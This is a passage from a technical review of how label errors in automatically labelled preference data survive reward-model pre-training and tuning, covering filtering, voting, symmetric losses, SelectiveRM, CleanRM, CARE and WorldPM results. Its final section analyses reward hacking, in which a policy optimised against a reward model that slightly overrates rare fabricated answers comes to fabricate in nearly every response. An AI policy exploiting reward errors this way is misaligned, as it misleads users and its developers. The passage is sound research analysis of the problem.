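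Filtering can make a reward model worse if the surviving errors share a feature. Suppose that 20,000 of the pairs compare a long, polished answer that misses part of the question with a plain answer that covers it, and that the plain answer is better. The labeller gets 9,000 of these pairs wrong. Most of the labels are still right, so a reward model trained on all of them learns a small gap of 0.20 in favour of the plain answer. But the labeller is most confident when it wrongly prefers the polished answer. The filter keeps 4,000 of these pairs, including all 3,200 errors that survive in the whole dataset. Now 80% of the labels on these pairs favour the polished answer, and the learned gap is 1.39 in its favour. The filter has reversed the ranking on these pairs while cutting the overall error rate by two thirds. A spot check of 200 surviving labels would find only about 16 errors, which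 would suggest that the filter had worked.

The filter also changes which pairs the reward model learns from. A label usually passes the filter because the pair was easy. A reward model that starts from the labeller, or from a similar model, probably ranks such pairs correctly already. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, the label contributes a gradient of only 0.05. The correct labels that the filter discards are mostly on harder pairs, from which the reward model could have learned more.

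### Voting over repeated predictions

Running the labeller several times on the same pair and taking the majority verdict makes the label more stable, but it improves the label only if the labeller is right more than half the time on that pair. If the labeller picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority of nine runs picks it 90% of the time. If the labeller picks the better response only 40% of the time, a majority of nine runs picks it 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 runs picks it about 2% of the time.

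Labelling the same pair of responses repeatedly can remove a bias if the repeats vary whatever causes it. For example, presenting the two responses in both orders cancels much of a labeller's preference for whichever comes first. Length and tone are harder to vary, because changing them changes the responses themselves.

Voting is riskier when a model trains on its own majority answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics by reinforcement learning and treated each model's most common answer to a problem as correct. Test scores rose at first, then fell sharply, and the share of majority answers that were correct had been declining before the fall. When the team used the true answers to mask problems with a wrong majority, training stayed stable. ConsistRM's use of past votes should slow this kind of decline, but those votes come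 from the same model and share its biases.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps every label but treats it as correct with probability 1 − ε. The penalty for large gaps that Wang and colleagues found in GRAM's smoothed loss takes only a few lines to derive. Write d for the gap between the model's outputs for "A" and "B", and suppose that the label is "A". The smoothed loss is

loss = −(1 − ε) · log sigmoid(d) − ε · log sigmoid(−d)

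Because sigmoid(−d) = e^(−d) · sigmoid(d), the second logarithm equals log sigmoid(d) − d. Substituting it gives

loss = −log sigmoid(d) + εd

The slope of this loss is sigmoid(d) − (1 − ε). Without smoothing, the slope is always negative, so a wider gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap is best. With smoothing, the slope reaches zero at

d = log((1 − ε) / ε)

which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2.

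The penalty prevents extreme scores, but it barely reduces the effect of a wrong label. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.99 and the label is wrongly "A", the gradient's magnitude is 0.99 without smoothing and 0.89 with it. Smoothing also doesn't undo errors already in the data. Random flips at a rate of 0.2 combined with smoothing of 0.1 have the same average effect as flips alone at a rate of 0.26. Any benefit has to come from limiting how strongly the model can memorise individual labels.

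That benefit was small in GRAM's experiments. Smoothing alone raised the 8-billion-parameter generative model's RewardBench average from 80.0% to 80.7%, compared with 85.1% for the full method. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, smoothing alone lowered the 8-billion model's average from 80.3% to 79.5% but raised the 3-billion model's from 77.2% to 78.1%. The paper nonetheless calls smoothing critical to training GRAM. Smoothing may help more combined with the first stage than alone, as softer targets seemed to when Ma and colleagues pre-trained their music model on pseudo-labels.

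### Losses that random flips cannot mislead

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace the Bradley-Terry loss altogether. Let z be the score gap in favour of the response that the label names. They use losses for which

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^z). If a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random, the expected loss becomes

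(1 − e) · ℓ(z) + e · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e) · ℓ(z) + eK

The flips shrink the loss and add a constant. Neither change affects which scores minimise it, provided that e is below one half.

The sigmoid loss also gives almost no weight to a label that the model confidently contradicts. In the case above, where the model gives the opposite outcome a probability of 0.99, the gradient is about 0.01 instead of 0.99. This protects the model from obvious mislabels, but it also means the model learns little from a correct label on a pair it confidently gets wrong.

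The method loses information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. With unlimited data, the sigmoid loss widens the gap between two responses' scores as far as the model allows, whether people prefer the better one 51% or 99% of the time. Nishimori and colleagues argue that the ranking is enough. They prove that if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty earns a higher true reward than the starting policy, unless all responses are equally good. This policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, which shifts probability from worse responses to better ones. The theorem guarantees some improvement but not the best policy available, and the size of the improvement still depends on the score gaps.

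A small experiment shows how large the protection can be. The team paired images of handwritten digits, gave digits with higher values higher rewards, and trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons with some labels flipped. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the models ranked correctly.

| Loss | Symmetric | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
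| Bradley-Terry | No | 89.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged (a straight line) | Yes | 77.7 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 91.2 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |
| Ramp (a line that levels off at both ends) | Yes | 92.2 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

The unhinged loss is also symmetric but did much worse than the other two, so symmetry alone is not enough in practice. The models were trained for 100 passes over the data, which gave those using the Bradley-Terry loss plenty of time to memorise wrong labels. Developers often train a reward model for only one or two passes, which would probably make the difference smaller.

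The language-model tests, which used a single pass, showed smaller differences. They trained policies directly on preference pairs, as in DPO, so they test the loss but not a separate reward model. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, a judging model chose the policy's answers over reference answers 60.7% of the time with the sigmoid loss and 55.5% with ordinary DPO. A smoothed version of DPO scored 54.4%, and a version corrected with the true flip rate scored 55.2%. The sigmoid loss also led by 3 points with no added flips, so only part of its advantage comes from tolerating flipped labels.

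The guarantee covers errors unrelated to the content of the pair. Nishimori and colleagues extend it to labellers whose error rate depends on which response is listed first, since swapping the responses swaps the label. They also mention a labeller that always favours GPT-4's output over an older model's. But a reward model can learn to recognise a model's style, so these errors may depend on a feature of the text. Nishimori and colleagues note that real errors often depend on the example, and leave that case to future work.

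### Dropping labels that contradict similar examples

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues built for noisy preference data, looks for labels that disagree with those of similar examples. It uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest matching between two collections of points. In each round of training, the method

1. represents every prompt and response as a vector, using a frozen language model;
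2. computes the reward model's current score for each one;
3. sets the cost of matching labelled example i to predicted score j as the squared distance between their vectors plus the loss between label i and score j;
4. finds the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the data;
5. trains the reward model on the matched examples.

A label that contradicts the predictions for similar responses matches poorly, so SelectiveRM tends to leave it out. Unlike a confidence filter, SelectiveRM repeats this selection as the reward model changes. It needs no trusted labels, but a developer would have to estimate the noise rate, because κ works best near one minus that rate.

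Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on labels for single responses, after flipping some of the labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model's scores explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every response the average label. SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Matching every example gave 0.259 on HelpSteer and 0.413 on UltraFeedback. Leaving examples out added about 0.05 more on each, which was less than a quarter of the total gain on HelpSteer but most of it on UltraFeedback.

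In these tests, the frozen vectors came from an existing reward model, which presumably made good and bad responses easier to separate. A developer in the first stage of the two-stage recipe may not have a reward model yet. But the gains persisted with vectors from ordinary language models, and with Qwen2.5-7B, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.648 to 0.735.

SelectiveRM depends on correct labels agreeing with their neighbours more than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when the errors follow a consistent pattern. For example, if a labeller passes 70% of the long, evasive answers it should reject, the correct 30% of labels look out of place, and SelectiveRM would tend to drop them.

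### Correcting labels with a small trusted set

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the noisy labels and estimates how likely each one is to be wrong. It avoids discarding examples partly because this may also remove hard but correct ones. Error rates that vary from example to example generally cannot be recovered from noisy labels alone, so the method also uses a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the clean training data in the main experiments.

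Each response x has a label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. A small network predicts two error rates for it: μ, the chance that a good response like this one gets the label 0, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets the label 1. The method then converts the label into an estimate of the truth:

estimate = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.5 and a label of 0 becomes about −0.17. On average, these corrected labels equal the true ones. A good response gets the label 1 in 70% of cases, so its average corrected label is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or about 1. The same calculation for a bad response gives 0.

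To train the network, CleanRM again uses optimal transport, this time to match the noisy examples and their estimates with the trusted examples and their labels. The penalty for matching two responses is higher when their content differs or their labels disagree. Training adjusts the error rates to minimize the total penalty, so that similar responses end up with similar labels in both sets.

The second stage trains the reward model on a corrected loss. Write ℓ₁ for the loss if the true label were 1 and ℓ₀ for the loss if it were 0. The two corrected losses are

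for a label of 1: [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

for a label of 0: [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

In the example, a label of 1 gives 1.5ℓ₁ − 0.5ℓ₀. If the estimated rates are right, the corrected loss, averaged over the possible automatic labels, equals the loss on the true label. This is nearly the opposite of label smoothing, which adds a little of the other label's loss instead of subtracting it.

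This correction can handle some errors that the other methods cannot. Suppose a labeller passes 70% of bad long answers and 95% of good ones. Most bad long answers then get the wrong label, but the correction still works because μ + ν is 0.75, and it only needs to be below 1. As the sum approaches 1, the correction becomes more sensitive to mistakes in the estimated rates. In this example, a label of 0 gets the loss 3.8ℓ₀ − 2.8ℓ₁, so even a small mistake would have a large effect.

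The table gives R² on clean test labels. The team flipped the training labels with probabilities that depended on a reward model's prediction for each example. Co-teaching keeps low-loss examples, on the theory that networks learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. FasTEN and TrainRef are earlier methods that use trusted labels.

| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
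|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | No | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| FasTEN | Yes | 0.119 | 0.437 | 0.733 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although several rivals had a lower average absolute error. Trusted labels were not enough by themselves, since SelectiveRM used none and still beat FasTEN, which had them. Estimating a separate error rate for each example mattered most. CleanRM's R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.100 when it used one rate for the whole dataset.

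On UltraFeedback, the gains from adding trusted labels levelled off at around 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training data. The extra labels made almost no difference when 5% of the noisy labels were wrong, but a clear difference when 15% were.

Two features of the experiments probably make the method look more effective than it is. The artificial errors followed a reward model's predictions, so a network that processes text similarly had a good chance of learning them. The comparison also omits a reward model trained on the trusted labels alone. Because training started from an existing reward model, a few thousand clean labels might have produced some of the improvement by themselves. CleanRM so far handles only labels for single responses, and the paper leaves preference pairs to future work.

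### Buying labels where they change the most

A developer with a budget for true labels can choose which examples to label. Wang and colleagues studied this choice in the same mathematics setting, with a method called CARE. The method uses true answers to problems bought during reinforcement learning, not judgements of preference pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward pre-training.

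CARE values a true answer by how much it would change the policy's update, measured as the distance between the advantages (GRPO's normalised rewards) computed from the true answer and those computed from the majority answer. Suppose eight attempts at a problem produce five copies of one wrong answer, two copies of the right answer and one other answer. The distance is about 5.3. If none of the eight is right, the distance is 2.8, because the true answer removes the mistaken reward for the majority answer but there is no correct attempt to reward instead. If the majority is right, the distance is zero, and buying the true answer is a waste because it doesn't change the update.

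CARE has to predict the distance because it depends on an answer that the developer hasn't bought yet. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is correct, and another estimates how many of the minority answers are correct. Both learn from the answers bought so far. CARE keeps the majority label on the problems where that label looks most reliable, buys answers where the predicted distance is greatest, and drops the rest.

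The table shows the average score of Qwen3-8B on six mathematics benchmarks. Every method that buys answers buys them for 20% of the problems.

| Source of answers | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 36.5 |
| Bought at random | 35.5 |
| Bought where the attempts disagree most | 36.9 |
| Bought where the true distance is greatest | 39.5 |
| CARE | 43.6 |
| True answers for every problem | 44.6 |

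Buying labels at random was no better than buying none, and buying them where the model was least certain helped very little, because that rule misses problems on which the model is confidently wrong. CARE even beat the version that used the true distances, which was possible because that version kept all the remaining majority answers, right or wrong. The simpler buying rules also improved when the team discarded those answers and trained only on the purchased ones. A good part of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from leaving out majority answers.

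### Why systematic errors need outside information

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, most labels in any group of similar examples are still correct. A symmetric loss, SelectiveRM or more data can make use of that majority without any trusted labels. Voting over repeated labels helps when the labeller is inconsistent, but not with forum votes or authorship labels, which come out the same every time.

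Systematic errors do not leave such a majority. Suppose that 80% of the long answers in a dataset are labelled "good". It could be that 80% are good and every label is right, or that only 40% are good and the labeller also passes two thirds of the bad ones. The labels look the same in both cases, so no filter, vote or loss that relies on them alone can distinguish the two. That requires other information, such as human judgements, a program that checks the answers, or another labeller with different biases.

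A fairly small number of trusted labels can show whether most of the automatic labels in a group are wrong, provided the trusted labels come from that group. If 70% of the automatic labels in a suspect group are wrong, 100 trusted labels from that group would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about 9 percentage points, and so to show that most are wrong. But if the group makes up 1% of the data and nobody suspects it, a random sample of 2,000 trusted labels would include only about 20 from the group.

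## Task-specific tuning and the errors it leaves in place

Task-specific tuning uses trusted labels, which are the expensive part of the process. The main economic argument for reward pre-training is that it reduces the number of trusted labels a developer needs. Tuning is also the last chance to correct errors the model learned from the automatic labels. A smaller set of trusted labels covers fewer of the cases the pre-trained model gets wrong, so these two aims conflict.

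### Early results with 500 and 5,000 pairs

In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested how much pre-training on automatically labelled data helps when trusted comparisons are scarce. They pre-trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on a mixture of forum votes and reverted Wikipedia edits, tuned each model on a small set of trusted comparisons, and tested it on seven tasks: judging summaries, choosing the right ending for a passage, and five kinds of ethical judgement. With 500 tuning pairs, pre-training clearly raised the average accuracy of models above about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. The benefit appeared even when the forum data had little in common with the task.

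Surprisingly, the pre-training data worked better after the team discarded some of its information. A ranked pair records that reply A beat reply B. The team split each pair into two comparisons, one ranking A tagged "good" above A tagged "bad", and the other ranking B tagged "bad" above B tagged "good". After tuning on 500 pairs, models pre-trained on these binary comparisons were about 5 points more accurate than models pre-trained on the original rankings. After tuning on 5,000 pairs, they were about 2 points more accurate.

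The team's explanation is that a model trained on ranked data learns a detailed ordering that may differ from the one the task needs, so tuning first has to "unscramble" it. An experiment on synthetic data appeared to confirm this. By this definition, WorldPM's pre-training looks ranked because it compares two replies directly, although the paper describes its approach as binary. WorldPM may therefore be harder to tune than a model pre-trained on the tagged comparisons.

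### GRAM's saving on summaries

GRAM's results on summaries suggest a much larger reduction in the human labels needed. Wang, Gan and colleagues tuned GRAM on 3,000 human comparisons of summaries, about 3% of the 92,000 available, and it reached 75.6% accuracy. A reward model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8%.

However, after its first stage on unlabelled responses, GRAM had already trained on 400,000 labelled preference pairs from a general collection. It therefore needed fewer labels for the particular task, but not fewer labels overall. The general collection also seems to contain comparisons of summaries, since the team had to filter them out for another experiment. GRAM may therefore have already learned from some of the 400,000 labels what it appeared to learn from the 3,000 task-specific ones.

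The paper's ablation suggests that this matters less than it might. A version of GRAM trained without the general labels reportedly performed about as well as the full version when adapted to summaries. If so, most of that performance came from the unlabelled first stage.

The separate experiment mentioned earlier tested how much the text used in that first stage matters. Every model in the table below except the first trained on 100,000 unlabelled response pairs. All of them then trained on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, apparently without the general labels.

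| Text used in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| No first stage | 56.5 |
| General responses, with summaries removed | 67.4 |
| General responses, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Training on text unrelated to summarisation produced a gain of 10.9 points, about 60% of the best version's 18.2. A developer with no suitable text can therefore still expect some benefit, but one who can generate responses for the target task should use them. The gains are large partly because the baseline was weak. After training on 5,000 labels, the model with no first stage was only 6.5 points better than guessing.

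GRAM's first stage has no preference labels, so this saving leaves open how much votes or pseudo-labels add.

### Tuning WorldPM on three sizes of dataset

WorldPM was pre-trained on preference labels. On each of three public datasets, Wang, Lin and colleagues compared a model tuned from WorldPM with one tuned from the ordinary language model of the same size. The datasets were HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, UltraFeedback, with about 100,000 pairs, and RLHFlow, with about 800,000.

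The paper reports gains of more than 5% on many tests, but these are relative changes. For example, the 72-billion-parameter model's score on RM-Bench's coding test rose from 60.75% to 69.30% after tuning on HelpSteer2, an increase of 8.55 percentage points that the paper lists as a gain of 14.08%. The table below gives simple averages of the changes in percentage points, calculated from the paper's style-corrected scores. "Checkable answers" covers eight tests with a verifiably right answer, "Opinions" three tests of subjective preference, "Hidden flaws" the three adversarial tests, and "Safety" four tests.

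| Tests | 7B, 7K pairs | 7B, 100K pairs | 7B, 800K pairs | 72B, 7K pairs | 72B, 100K pairs | 72B, 800K pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Opinions | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Hidden flaws | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Safety | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

WorldPM helped most with the smallest dataset, as expected of a method meant to reduce the need for labels. With 800,000 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model improved by less than a point in any category and got slightly worse in two. Gains on opinions were small throughout, although developers need a reward model most for opinions.

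These results also give a rough estimate of how many labels the pre-training replaces. On checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9% with WorldPM and the 7,000 tuning pairs in HelpSteer2. Without WorldPM, it averaged 72.2% with UltraFeedback's 100,000 pairs and 78.1% with RLHFlow's 800,000. The 7-billion-parameter model's averages rank the same way, at 69.9%, 68.1% and 72.4%. Adding WorldPM therefore raised the average more than switching from HelpSteer2 to UltraFeedback did, but less than switching to RLHFlow.

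This does not quite show that pre-training replaced 93,000 labels, because the three datasets differ in content and in who labelled them as well as in size. Trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2 under strict quality control, while a language model labelled UltraFeedback. A cleaner test would tune on random subsets of one dataset, as the GRAM experiments did.

Safety scores did not change in a consistent direction. The largest rise and the largest fall were both on RewardBench's safety test with the 7-billion-parameter model, which gained 3.9 points when tuned on HelpSteer2 and lost 2.3 when tuned on UltraFeedback. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the mixed results at 72 billion parameters may come from WorldPM learning in pre-training to be cautious about requests that sound alarming but are harmless. The scores are not enough to tell whether this is right, because the changes at that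 size on RM-Bench's two safety tests ranged from −1.3 to +1.6 points and the tables give no margins of error.

More pre-training generally led to better results after tuning. The team tuned versions of the 72-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 5 million, 10 million and 15 million forum pairs. Most of the benefit had appeared by 5 million pairs. After that, accuracy on checkable answers rose fairly steadily, while the subjective measures fluctuated.

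### A large gain from 1,000 examples

GRAM-R², the reward model that writes reasons for its verdicts, has the largest reported gain from a small tuning set. Wang, Mu and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 comparisons in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It scored 17.1 points higher than a generative reward model made by training a language model directly on the same examples.

The comparison is biased in favour of GRAM-R². The 1,000 examples came from HelpSteer3, which the pipeline had already used to train the model that writes the reasons and to tune the finished reward model. GRAM-R² may therefore have trained on some of these examples before the experiment began. It had also trained on a million other labelled pairs, while the other model had trained on none.

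At every size of tuning set, GRAM-R² also beat the generative reward model trained on the same million pairs. This is a fairer comparison, but the 17.1-point figure does not apply to it.

### Why tuning can miss an error

Tuning changes a reward model only through the pairs in the tuning set. A simplified reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of features of the response, makes the consequence easy to see:

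r = w · f

Here f lists the features, such as correctness and length, and w lists their weights. For each tuning pair, let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the labelled outcome. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the weights is

−(1 − p) · Δ

so each training step adds some multiple of Δ to the weights. After tuning by ordinary gradient descent,

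w(tuned) = w(pre-trained) + c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂ + …

where each c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on how wrong the model was about that pair. If the two responses in every tuning pair have the same length, every Δ is zero for length, and the pre-trained weight on length survives unchanged.

Suppose a reward model pre-trained on forum votes gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 points for every extra hundred words. The developer then tunes it on pairs of answers of similar length, which raises the reward for correctness to 2 points but leaves the reward for length unchanged. The tuned model does better on new pairs of the same kind, so the tuning appears to have worked. But a wrong answer that is 500 words longer than a right one still scores higher, because it gains 2.5 points for length and loses only 2 for being wrong.

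Tuning on pairs of different lengths may not reduce the weight on length, and may increase it if the longer response is usually the better one. Only pairs in which the shorter response is better lower the weight, and a small tuning set may have few of them. The factor 1 − p also limits the correction, because pairs that the model already confidently ranks correctly barely change the weights.

A real reward model is more complicated because tuning also changes its features. Training on one kind of pair can shift the scores of quite different responses, which may reduce an inherited error or make it worse. But the developer has no reason to expect an error to disappear if the tuning set contains no evidence against it.

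A held-out sample from the tuning data will not reveal the problem, because it has the same gap. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose each final model by its loss on data from the same source as the tuning set. This is a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but it does little to detect errors on other kinds of data. Their separate benchmarks were more informative.

Heavier tuning is only a partial fix, because it can erase useful knowledge along with the errors. Before tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% at detecting factual errors inserted into chat answers. After tuning on UltraFeedback, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 79.5%, slightly below the 80.2% of the version without the forum pre-training. The team suggests that simple features are easily disrupted and that performance then drifts towards whatever the tuning data supports.

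### Label noise in the pre-training of image models

The most direct experiments on whether label errors persist after tuning come from computer vision. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) pre-trained image models on deliberately corrupted labels, adapted them to other tasks, and measured how much of the damage remained. The work extends *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), which reported the same main result on a smaller range of models and tuning methods.

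The team pre-trained models in two ways. Some models learned to sort the images of ImageNet, a standard collection, into a thousand classes, after the team had changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels to a random wrong class. Others learned to match images with their captions, after the team had swapped captions between images at the same rates. The team then adapted the models to new datasets without adding further errors.

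They tested the adapted models both in-domain, on images from the same distribution as the tuning images, and out-of-domain, on images from a different distribution. For example, a model tuned on photographs might have to recognise sketches. "Out-of-domain" here refers to a difference between the tuning data and the test data, not between the pre-training data and the tuning data.

Label noise of 5% or 10% slightly improved in-domain results, while larger amounts made them worse. Out-of-domain results got worse with every increase in noise. A developer who tested only on familiar images could therefore conclude that some noise was harmless or even useful, even though it had made the model less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

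Training with 5% noise made ResNet-50, a common image network, a slightly better starting point for other in-domain tasks but slightly worse at the task it was trained on. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.96% to 79.18%. The benefits for other tasks were very small. When the team adapted the network to finding objects in images, the average precision of one method was 38.5 with clean labels, 38.6 with 10% noise and 37.9 with 30%.

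Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal representations. They represented each image as a vector and used singular value decomposition, which breaks a set of vectors down into independent directions and gives each direction a number, σ, for its strength. One of their measures is the entropy of the strengths,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

which is high when many directions matter about equally. The other is −log p₁, where p₁ is the share of the strongest direction. With strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the strongest direction has half of the total and the entropy is 1.21. With strengths of 2.5, 2, 1.75 and 1.75, its share falls to 31% and the entropy rises to 1.37.

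Noise in pre-training moved the models this way. The team thinks a little noise makes a model use more directions, which gives later tasks more features to use, but with more noise the extra directions mostly store the noise. The strongest directions, which seem to carry over best to unfamiliar data, also lose some of their share. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is a correlation between the measures and the accuracies.

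The difference between clean and noisy pre-training shrank as the team updated more of the model. They tried training only a new final layer, adding small trainable modules inside a frozen network (a method called LoRA), and updating every weight. When they updated every weight, the difference was no longer prominent for ResNet-50, but a clear gap remained for ViT-B-16, a larger network with a different architecture.

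Two networks are too few to show that pre-training errors are harder to correct in larger models, which would be a concern for reward models with billions of parameters. ViT-B-16 was also more sensitive to noise than ResNet-50. At 30% noise, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen by 10.6 points before any tuning, compared with 6.9 for ResNet-50, so it may have had more damage to repair.

These findings may not carry over to reward models. The image classifiers learned their features from the noisy labels, while a reward model starts from a language model that already has rich features. Reward pre-training on noisy labels might therefore damage the features less and mainly distort how the model turns them into a score, and tuning could correct that distortion more easily. On the other hand, the image experiments used random errors, which are easier to correct than errors that correlate with some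 property of the response.

The music reward model of Ma and colleagues is a loose parallel. Softening its pseudo-labels improved the results after tuning, and softening acts, on average, like randomly flipping a few of them.

### Errors that several reward models share

Developers sometimes combine several reward models in the hope that their errors will cancel. This works less well if the models inherit the same errors. Suppose that each model's error on a response has variance σ², and that any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n models then has an error variance of

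σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With five models and a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls to 36% of its original value and the typical error falls by 40%. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 84% and the typical error by about 8%. Adding more models hardly helps in the second case, because the variance can't fall below 80% of its original value.

Shared errors also make disagreement between models less useful as a warning. Bai and colleagues saw this weakness in their own check with two reward models. If all five models learned from the same forum votes that confident answers are better, they will all overrate a confident false answer.

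Eisenstein and colleagues' 2023 paper *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models sharing a pre-training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) tend to share errors, so combining them helps less. The seed was for pre-training the underlying language model, so the finding applies to reward models in general. Reward pre-training adds a second long stage that the models may share, and sharing it very probably makes their errors more alike. A developer who wants independent reward models would have to vary the reward pre-training data as well as the tuning data, which gives up part of the saving.

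The same problem arises on a larger scale with a foundation reward model. If ten teams adapt one model to ten tasks, an error that survives tuning can appear in all ten reward models and then in the policies trained against them. Each team may test its own model carefully and still miss the error, since the tests concentrate on that team's task. Errors caused by deliberately falsified labels in the shared data could spread the same way.

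One advantage of sharing a foundation model is that when one team finds an error, the others have a reason to look for it, and correcting the foundation model could help all of them. But a team's finished reward model gets the correction only if the team repeats its tuning on the new version.

### Errors from the language model and errors from reward pre-training

A reward model can inherit errors from the language model it is built on, as well as from the automatic labels. Chen and colleagues note that biases in large pre-training datasets can pass into later tasks and cause undesirable behaviour.

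The errors that tuning leaves in a reward model may include biases about values. A language model's training text associates some qualities with praise and others with blame, and different models learn from different mixtures of text. One model might therefore start with a bias towards answers that stress personal ambition, and another with a bias towards answers that stress consideration for others. Few preference datasets contain enough comparisons on such points to override the initial bias, so it can survive in the reward model even though no annotator ever expressed it.

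This concern applies to every reward model built on a language model, with or without reward pre-training. Reward pre-training adds whatever the model learns from that stage's labels, such as the tastes of one forum's readers, the habits of the stronger model in a generated pair, or the mistakes of a model that supplied pseudo-labels.

To find which errors come from the language model, researchers can train reward models from different language models on identical preference data. To find how reward pre-training affects errors, they can tune two copies of one language model on identical trusted labels, with reward pre-training for only one of them. The WorldPM experiments use the second design, and they suggest that reward pre-training can remove errors as well as add them.

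Style is the clearest example. Wang, Lin and colleagues report each test score with and without a correction for length and formatting. A large difference suggests that style caused some of the reward model's errors. OffsetBias, one of the adversarial tests, pairs good responses with polished but wrong ones. On this test, the 7-billion-parameter model tuned on HelpSteer2 alone scored 63.8% without the correction and 78.9% with it, a difference of 15.1 points. With WorldPM's pre-training, the scores were 82.4% and 86.6%, a difference of 4.2 points.

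The uncorrected scores are probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, which normally uses the reward model's raw output. On that measure, forum pre-training made the small model far better at rejecting polished wrong answers, even though the forum votes somewhat favoured longer answers. The advantage did not extend to the largest model and dataset (72 billion parameters and 800,000 tuning pairs), where the difference due to style was 4.7 points without WorldPM and 5.6 with it.

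## How optimisation magnifies the errors that remain

Because training favours whatever scores well, a reward model can be right about almost every response and still ruin the policy trained against it.

### Why a rare error can outweigh the average

The KL-penalised objective shows how strong this effect can be. For a single prompt, write r(y) for the reward model's score of response y, π_ref for the starting policy and β for the weight on the KL penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

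Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The solution, stated earlier without proof, is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, rearrange the formula as r(y) = β · log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π\*.

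Z cancels when two responses are compared:

odds of A against B = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Overrating A by one point therefore multiplies its odds by e^(1/β), which gives the earlier factors of about 7 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Suppose the starting policy gives a fabricated answer once in 100,000 responses. The reward model scores all other responses correctly and, to keep the arithmetic simple, gives them the same score. The table shows what share of the optimal policy's responses are fabricated.

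| β | Fabrication scores 1 point above the rest | Fabrication scores 2 points above the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 0.15% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 99.98% |

An accuracy test on 10,000 responses from the starting policy would have only about a 10% chance of including a fabrication. The reward model would look nearly perfect on that test, but reinforcement learning with it could produce a policy that fabricates in almost every response.

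By contrast, a reward model whose every score is off by 0.1 points, up or down at random, does much less harm, even though its average error is thousands of times larger. If the errors are independent of quality, they cancel out of the formula, and at a given β the optimal policy's responses are on average as good as they would be with perfect scores. The only harm is that the policy moves further from its starting point than it needed to.

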